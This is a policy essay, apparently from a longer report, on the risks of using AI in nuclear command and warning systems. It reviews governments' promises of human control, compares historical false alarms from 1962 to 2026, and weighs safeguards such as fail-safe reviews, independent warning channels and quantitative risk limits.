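Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems "incredibly dangerous" and accept that giving up human control raises the risk of nuclear war. The threat is credible because a leader cannot stop the machine after a deliberate challenge, but the danger is that he cannot stop it after a navigation error either. Somebody would have to define "intervention" in advance, in terms that software could detect. If an allied aircraft strayed across the line, as Maultsby's U-2 did in 1962, the system would have no basis for distinguishing it from the start of a counterattack.

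### What governments have promised

The three Western nuclear powers made their clearest promises in 2022. In a strategy for military AI, Britain promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised, in a paper for the United Nations, to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons.

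The word "informing" makes the joint promise unusually broad, because it could cover a satellite alarm or an intelligence summary as well as the order to fire. Later texts were narrower. The retired general Jack Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the joint paper does not mention AI. He adds that a draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained nearly the same sentence, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

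In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. Later descriptions of it tend to be broader. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, and Shanahan extends it to carrying out a launch as well as authorizing one. Both readings are reasonable, but the White House's wording covers only the decision.

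Congress put a related principle into the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The section provides for no penalties or inspections, and a later Congress can change it. Congress did not pass a stricter bill from 2023 that would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

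In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and to say so in their published policies. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The United States had already made a similar promise on its own, so its vote shows that a government may accept human control over launch and still oppose an international resolution that calls for it.

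### Two accounts of Shenzhen

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

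The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent described the result on American television the next day, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Within a few sentences, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but the other two probably would not.

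The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military operations or nuclear weapons, and it presents the statement as Xi's own view rather than an agreement between the two men. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but in a dispute over an autonomous weapon, Beijing could truthfully say that its published account never mentioned one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

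| Promise | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political statement |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defense act, fiscal year 2025 | AI's effect on nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Domestic policy, which Congress can change |
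| UN General Assembly, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Recommendation |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Major military operations | Political statement |

None of these promises binds one nuclear power to another, and none includes a way to check that a government is keeping it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce one. The wider treaty system doesn't help, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but the images don't show whether a program in a command bunker waits for a person, and a government could change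 that program within minutes of an inspection.

Governments also have no shared definition of the human control they have promised, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One state may mean a human in the loop, and another a human "on the loop", who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. States have also not said which steps towards a launch must remain under human oversight.

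A person switched Perimeter on, and a crew had to fire the command rockets, so Russia could say that humans were involved throughout. The system would satisfy Bessent's formula and arguably Biden and Xi's. It would be harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, because sensors and a failed communications check would largely have informed the crew's decision.

These promises still have some value because they give officers and legislators a standard to cite against anyone who proposes full automation, which could become more tempting if warning times shrink. AI Frontiers argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on decisions about politics and war, and that AI will therefore never have the role it has in films. If that is right, governments have given up something they did not want anyway, so the promise is easy to keep but removes less danger.

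### Errors before the launch decision

Shanahan objects that a rule requiring human control over launch applies too late. By the time a president decides, software may already have shaped what the sensors appear to show, what the intelligence summary includes and which options the staff presents. The president may not know that AI was involved. A country can therefore launch because of a machine's mistake even if everyone in the chain follows the rule.

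The false report about the Chinese ship followed this pattern at a lower level. People made every decision, so the boarding would have complied with every version of the Shenzhen understanding.

Shanahan is particularly worried about systems outside nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them. An error in one model could pass into the next while each system looks sound to its operators. He thinks the risk from language models is underestimated and more immediate than their distance from nuclear forces suggests, because analysts elsewhere may use them in assessments that nuclear planners later read. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option.

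The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* also raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) makes the same point directly. It adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits more creative ways to end a crisis.

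Writers disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. The specialists who met in Washington earlier that year understood that it was already present in early warning. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes it as beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since some writers count older rule-based software as AI and others do not. Shanahan's argument does not depend on how far AI has entered nuclear systems, because he is describing influence from outside them.

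His objection has a limit, too, because a rule against every machine influence on a nuclear decision would prohibit radar. Warning systems misled officers long before AI, and leaders have always decided on information that other people selected. The test should be whether somebody can trace a claim to its source and check it in the time available. A supervisor needs to be able to do this, among other things, to catch a weapon's mistake.

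### Safeguards and the failures they would prevent

**Fail-safe reviews** are independent, periodic inspections of nuclear and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A good review might have caught the design flaws behind NORAD's false warnings of June 1980. A government can carry one out alone, without having to trust its rival.

NTI warns that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system and that it will then behave largely as designed. Adequate testing is difficult because even if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, an inspector can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million realistic trials without an error. Real nuclear crises are far too rare to provide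 them, and a software update could make the results obsolete.

A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests borrowing from civil nuclear regulation, which can set a required level of safety without prescribing the technology. That would suit AI, which changes quickly, but a regulator would face the same shortage of evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends criteria for how and when to keep people in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. Such criteria would at least give reviewers something definite to check. Reviews also depend on honest records, which the military did not always keep in 1962.

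More time to decide would help against false alarms of almost any origin, including ones that nobody has thought of, because the absence of explosions would eventually show that the alarm was false. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The Rome Declaration, a July 2026 appeal by Nobel laureates and other experts, also called for longer decision timelines, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

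A state that stops planning to launch on warning reduces the risk of its own mistakes even if its rival cannot verify the change, but it may lose its silos in a real attack. The extra time to decide would also have done little to reduce the risk from RYAN, whose analysts were waiting for an attack with no expected date. AI could push governments toward launch on warning. Su and colleagues warn that a state may adopt it if it fears for its ability to retaliate, perhaps because a rival's AI is getting better at finding its forces.

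**Independent warning channels** protect against common-cause failures. If two channels each give a false alarm on one day in 100 and their errors are independent, both will give false alarms on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If a shared cause produces a tenth of each channel's errors and the rest are independent, this will happen about once in 930 days, nearly 11 times as often.

Installing the same model in both channels could therefore reduce safety more than its accuracy improves it. In their full NTI report on AI and emerging technologies, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities of commercial innovation. AI could provide that confidence by giving a third assessment, as long as officers can still see the original satellite and radar data without it. But requiring several channels to agree makes it easier to miss a real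 attack, so it works best for a country that can safely wait.

The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. They are meant to stop AI systems from escalating in response to each other faster than people can react. The five-second trading pause on the Chicago exchange during the 2010 flash crash shows that a short stop can be enough to break this kind of cycle.

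It is hard to define which actions a barrier should forbid. In Posen's scenario, NATO officers would not have thought to program a barrier against attacks on Soviet radars. Narrow rules are easier to write and test. For example, a government could prevent its autonomous drones from following missile submarines, or its cyber tools from running on networks it has identified as nuclear. A barrier can also fail, as the Patriot standby rule did in 2003, and one that wrongly blocked a real order would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

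Incident agreements and hotlines help after a real accident that the other side might mistake for an attack. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidental or unauthorized incidents that could lead to a nuclear detonation. China and the United States could use the channel they agreed to in September 2026 to give similar notice when an AI agent enters a foreign network without orders.

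A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A message about an intrusion is more convincing if it arrives before the other side has found the intrusion, because a real attacker would rarely give up surprise. An agreement that sets a deadline for notification would therefore be more useful than a hotline alone. The government sending the message also needs to know what its own systems have done, so the hotline depends on internal monitoring.

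Perry World House argues that cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier than cooperation on either alone. It reasons that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would remain relevant for years. It also notes that commercial testing standards are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programs. Su and colleagues favor small, achievable goals, such as identifying which features of AI systems each side finds most destabilizing.

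If two countries shared some of their warning data, an officer with a false alarm would have another source to check. American and Russian officers monitored such data together in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case computer date errors produced false warnings. Later that year their presidents agreed to build a permanent center in Moscow, but it never opened.

Advance notice of launches is a simpler form of the same idea. Perry World House counts three Chinese missile tests in the Pacific since the 1980s, the latest in July 2026, and warning crews need to be able to tell such tests from attacks. Notice helps only if it reaches those crews. Norway told Russia about its research rocket in 1995, but the message did not get to the officers watching the radar. Shared data would help most with false alarms caused by sunlight, satellites or other countries' rockets, and least when an officer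 suspected that the country sharing the data was attacking and had altered the data to hide it.

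## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Keeping a person in charge of a launch helps only if that person can catch the error that would cause it. The table compares thirteen incidents from 1962 to 2026 by how the error began and what stopped it. Four of them could not have started a war between rivals but are still useful for comparing safeguards. In three of these, forces fired on their own side's aircraft, and the fourth took place in a financial market.

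| Incident | First fault | How the error spread | Time available | What stopped it | What that depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa report, 1962 | Test tape on a live radar | Station reported it to NORAD as a missile | About 5 minutes | No explosion followed | Independent evidence, after the predicted impact |
| Bear at Duluth, 1962 | Guard shot at an intruder | Crews took the alarm for war | Minutes | Phone call to Duluth, in the best-known account | Independent evidence, and lucky timing |
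| Lost U-2, 1962 | Pilot could not see the stars clearly | Soviet and then American fighters took off | Over an hour | Soviet fighters could not reach him, and he glided home | Mostly luck |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Captain took signaling for an attack | He probably called for the nuclear torpedo | Seconds | Blocked stairway, and Arkhipov | Luck |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test scenario in the live system | Computers sent it to other command posts | Minutes | Sensors showed no missiles | Independent evidence |
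| NORAD, June 1980 | Failing chip | Filler messages looked like warnings | Minutes | Sensors showed no missiles, and screens disagreed | Independent evidence |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Every check used the same light | Up to 30 minutes | Petrov doubted a five-missile attack, and other operators saw nothing | Independent evidence, and judgment against the rules |
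| Able Archer, 1983 | Exercise resembled preparations for war | Soviet forces went on alert | Days | Perroots advised against an American alert | Judgment on incomplete information |
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder probably lost power | Computer labeled the jet a missile | About 1 minute | Nothing | – |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | An order to get ready fired a missile | Very short | Nothing | – |
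| Flash crash, 2010 | Large automatic sale | Trading programs reacted to one another | Minutes | Five-second pause | Procedure |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Identification system kept failing | Crew took unknown aircraft for missiles | Short | Nothing, for the jet it hit | – |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot misidentified the cargo | Report circulated in the standard format | Probably hours or days | Officials reexamined the report | Unknown: a required check or somebody's doubt |

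Independent evidence helped end five of the thirteen incidents, and an automatic procedure clearly ended only one. The thirteen include only incidents that someone noticed and wrote about, so the counts do not show how often each kind of ending occurs.

### Trusted formats and second sources

Errors were most convincing when they came in a form people had learned to trust, as with the test tape of 1962 and the chatbot's report of 2026. After the first fault, most of the people and machines involved passed the error on by working normally.

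Agreement among warnings was often worthless as confirmation because they all drew on one source, as in the alarms of November 1979 and September 1983. Having a separate source to check made more difference than having extra time. In November 1979, officers with direct sensor data noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had about a minute, but they had nothing to compare their screen with.

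In several cases, one side took precautions that the other could see. In 1962 American fighters took off partly in response to Soviet fighters, and in 1983 the sequence stopped because an American general chose not to respond to the Soviet alert.

Three cases do not fit the pattern of false data. Soviet radar correctly detected an American military aircraft in 1962, the captain of B-59 saw real searchlights and heard real gunfire, and Soviet listeners in 1983 heard real NATO messages. The Soviets could still misread what the other side intended, and no second sensor could have corrected that. The outcomes of these cases also depended most on luck or on one person's judgment. The flash crash does not fit the pattern either, because the trading programs did what their designers had told them to do.

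### Luck or good safeguards?

Researchers disagree about why no such incident has led to nuclear war. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined thirteen cases from 1962 to 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the British institute Chatham House, and concluded that the world had been lucky. They write that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions by making their own decisions, often against protocol. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* and found that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions, and that no incident had come very close to nuclear use.

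In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) is also skeptical of nuclear alarm and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Tertrais, quoted by SpaceWar, accepts that "the risks of misunderstanding and poorly managed incidents do exist".

Part of the dispute is about what counts as luck. If a careful officer ignores a bad rule, one side can call the outcome lucky, and the other can call the officer's judgment a safeguard that worked. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, later led a European project that looked for past incidents in which factors beyond human control had prevented a catastrophe. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, the European Commission's account of the project, lists protocol violations among those factors, even though people chose to commit them.

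A better test is whether the incident would have ended the same way if a different person had been on duty or if events had happened a few seconds earlier or later. The two NORAD alarms pass easily, since officers at more than one command post saw that the warnings were false. Both are on the Chatham House list, but they are weak evidence that luck mattered. B-59 fails the test and is hard to reconcile with Tertrais's view unless it is one of his exceptions. Perroots's decision falls in between, because the CIA conceded that another officer might have recommended an alert.

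The two camps sometimes disagree about the facts as well. In *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Kaplan read newly released American documents on Able Archer as proof that the superpowers had come closer to war than historians knew, whereas Miles denies that there was a war scare.

### What decades without nuclear war can prove

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be studied. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) gives the textbook example of researchers who can examine only the damaged aircraft that got home, so they never see the damage that brings a plane down. Historians of nuclear alarms have a similar problem, because if an alarm had led to all-out war, there might be no historians left to study it.

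*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which is about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, gives a formula for this effect. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and *Q* the chance that observers survive it. The chance that surviving observers find a catastrophe in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 10 percent and *Q* is 90 percent, the result is about 9 percent, so their history is a fair guide to the danger. If *Q* is 1 percent, the result is about 0.1 percent, and survivors who trusted their history would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90.

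The bias is therefore serious for all-out war but small for lesser accidents. If a bomb had exploded in a plane crash or one missile had launched by mistake, many people would have survived to write about it. No such nuclear explosion is on record, which is evidence that some safeguards work.

Even for all-out war, years without one are some evidence that the risk is low. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight gives the analogy of juggling chainsaws while climbing without a rope. A few months without an accident are some evidence that the hobby is safe, but they don't outweigh the strong reasons to think it dangerous. Dynomight thinks 62 uneventful years should likewise modestly lower estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

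Sixty-two years without war is only modest evidence that the risk is low. The chance of going that long without war would be 54 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year, and 94 percent if it were 0.1 percent. That is less than twice as likely under the lower risk, so the record hardly helps distinguish between the two. But at 7 percent a year, the top of the range that Barrett and colleagues estimated for inadvertent war, the chance is only about 1 percent.

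Risk estimates for individual near misses can also look implausible when combined. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes an interviewer who would have given some near misses a 25 percent chance of leading to war, until she noticed that such estimates together made the absence of war very surprising. Her guest replied that such large totals might mean the estimates were wrong. If each of the thirteen Chatham House cases had carried a 25 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 2 percent. At 1 percent each, it would have been 88 percent.

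Industrial safety records support the lower figure. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* cites estimates of between 50 and 3,000 near misses for every accident, depending on the industry and the definition. It concludes that survivorship bias is not needed to explain the absence of nuclear war. However, by a looser definition, NORAD alone had far more near misses than the thirteen Chatham House counted in four decades.

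Records of where each error stopped and why could help separate the two readings. If safeguards work, most errors should stop early, at the check meant to catch them. If luck stops them, some should get through several checks and then stop for reasons nobody planned. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats. Four alarms in that period reached a threat assessment conference, and none reached a conference with the president. That drop favors Tertrais's reading, but the figures cover only one country, outside a major crisis. The incidents on October 27, 1962, favor Chatham House's reading.

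Lewis and colleagues point out that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and that this does not mean there have been none. Governments could also produce better evidence by giving the same ambiguous warning to a hundred crews in realistic simulators. Petrov's decision would look ordinary if 99 crews rejected the warning, and lucky if only 50 did. However, crews who guessed that they were in a test might be calmer than he was.

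### Does normal-accident theory fit AI?

How dangerous AI looks depends partly on what people think has prevented accidental nuclear war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people who credit luck should see AI in nuclear systems as inherently risky, unless an algorithm is as reliable and explainable as a calculator. People who credit planning and training may find the risk manageable.

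The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, and that promises of meaningful human control are therefore largely inadequate. Scharre's fear of a flash war is, in Perrow's terms, a fear of tight coupling between two armies. Johnson's fictional 2030 war in the Taiwan Strait combines tight coupling with interactions that neither side foresees.

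The theory fits the NORAD alarm of June 1980, the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 and the flash crash well.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits other cases poorly. Perrow distinguished normal accidents, in which failures interact unexpectedly, from accidents in which one part fails and the rest follows predictably. The Tornado's transponder failed, and a computer known to misclassify aircraft misclassified the plane. The strike group around the Gettysburg had not addressed known faults. The false report of 2026, the only one of the thirteen incidents that a modern AI model caused, was hardly a normal accident. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and people passed it along without checking it, although they probably had time to. Ordinary diligence could have prevented all three, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow's.

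People often use normal accident theory in a way that no evidence could refute. They take an accident as confirmation, a near miss as proof that an accident was possible, and a decade without accidents as a sign only that the inevitable has not happened yet. There is also no agreed scale for interactive complexity or tight coupling, so it is easy to find both in any system after it fails.

A testable version of the theory would have to predict rates. For example, it might predict that command posts using AI to combine their sensor data would have a higher number of serious false alarms per thousand hours of exercises than otherwise similar posts without it. It might also predict that most of the extra alarms would come from connections between parts that work correctly by themselves. If the posts with AI had fewer serious false alarms, including fewer from these connections, the theory would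 be wrong about that use of AI.

### Which errors AI could make worse

A false assessment from a modern model would probably be more plausible than the random numbers of June 1980, and harder to question if officers cannot follow the model's reasoning. The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship was believable enough that aircraft took off in response.

Rival states that used models trained on much the same material could also misread an event in the same way at the same time. This is conjecture, because states keep such systems secret. Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers were inconsistent, but that would offer little protection, because random disagreement does not help an officer tell which answer is wrong.

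A deeper problem is the lack of training data on rare events. Horowitz points out that regular missile tests and satellite launches provide enough data on missile launches, but nuclear missile attacks have never happened, so developers would have to use simulated ones. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation, and a model that had learned from simulations what an attack looks like might be extremely confident that a stray exercise was real.

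At the Federation of American Scientists' second meeting on this subject, in February 2026, participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). This makes it hard to certify a model for a rare emergency based on its performance on ordinary days.

One panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people takes time and limits what governments do. Waiting did help with the Tampa report and during Able Archer. Horowitz adds that time pressure makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgments. He also warns that a government that fully trusted its software might employ fewer watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position to doubt the software.

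### Which errors AI could prevent

AI would help most by checking data that people now take on trust. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi cautions that a system good at detecting a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

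Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks, in the Federation's report, that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated warning systems. He gives no figures, but he is right to compare AI with existing systems, which have reported sunlight and test data as missiles, rather than with a perfect system. A program that looked for signs of test data could have caught the November 1979 error in seconds, and like the message checks NORAD added in 1980, it would not need advanced AI.

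Software's performance also does not decline from boredom, which matters in a job that consists almost entirely of waiting. But relying on software can make people less vigilant. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, valid indicators contradicted it. The specialists at the Federation's meeting wanted evaluators to test people and software together, because a good model can still make the team perform worse.

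If faster analysis saves time, it will help leaders only if they believe the software when it identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Excessive trust is the greatest danger early on. Later, when trust is too low, leaders might ignore a correct finding that no attack is under way. He thinks a little too much distrust could be a useful hedge in missile warning.

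This suggests allowing AI to cast doubt on an alarm but not to confirm one. Such a system could have helped with the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 without creating a new way to start a war. Its mistakes would instead make a real attack easier to miss, a risk that is less serious for a country whose forces can survive one.

AI would probably not have helped much in the most dangerous cases. It could help most with false data in warning systems, but people rejected the warnings in those incidents anyway. It might have saved the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had no second source, if it could have drawn on wider data about the airspace. It would have helped least aboard B-59 or during Able Archer, when people had accurate information but needed to understand what an enemy meant. Judging by these cases, AI would probably reduce the risk of accidental war somewhat if it checked sensor data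 separately. It would probably increase the risk by more if states used it to replace separate sources, or used the time it saved to act faster, because independent evidence and time to think stopped most of the errors.

### Could reactor safety rules set a limit?

Regulators of civil nuclear power already set numerical limits on accidents that have rarely or never happened. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose setting such limits for nuclear command, and suggest that countries could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year.

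Analysts would estimate that risk with an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safeguard, much as Hellman proposed for deterrence. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may compare it with the original sensor readings. If every safeguard fails, the false threat leads to a recommendation to strike.

Suppose the system produces a convincing false alarm of an attack once in ten years, and three safeguards, the last of them the leaders' own caution, each independently fail one time in a hundred. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million a year, which is exactly the limit. But if the operators' sensor display relies on the same model as the automatic check, the operators may miss half of the errors that the check misses. The risk would then rise to one in 200,000 a year,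 50 times the limit.

An event tree makes part of the problem testable, because about 300 realistic trials without a failure would support a failure rate of one in a hundred for a single safeguard. Testing whether two safeguards fail together is harder, because researchers would need about 300 cases in which the first had already failed. At one failure per hundred trials, that would take about 30,000 trials. Trials cannot show how a president would respond to a warning that seemed real.

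Hellman adds that a crisis can be dangerous to any degree, unlike a cooling pump, which either works or does not, and that it is often hard to say which of two crises was worse. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly. For that reason, reactor regulators still require several layers of protection, however good the calculated figure is. Saltini and Pan also accept that countries may find they cannot measure the risk with confidence, but think this discovery would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

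The proposed limit is also far below most published estimates of the current risk. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 percent a year, which is 90,000 times the limit. Either their model greatly overestimates the risk or existing command systems exceed the limit even without AI.

A relative limit would be easier to apply. Saltini and Pan's broader goal is that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. To test a proposed system, a government could run the same crews through the same false alarms with and without it, and count how many alarms got past each safeguard. This could show whether the system had weakened those safeguards, though it would not reveal the true yearly risk.
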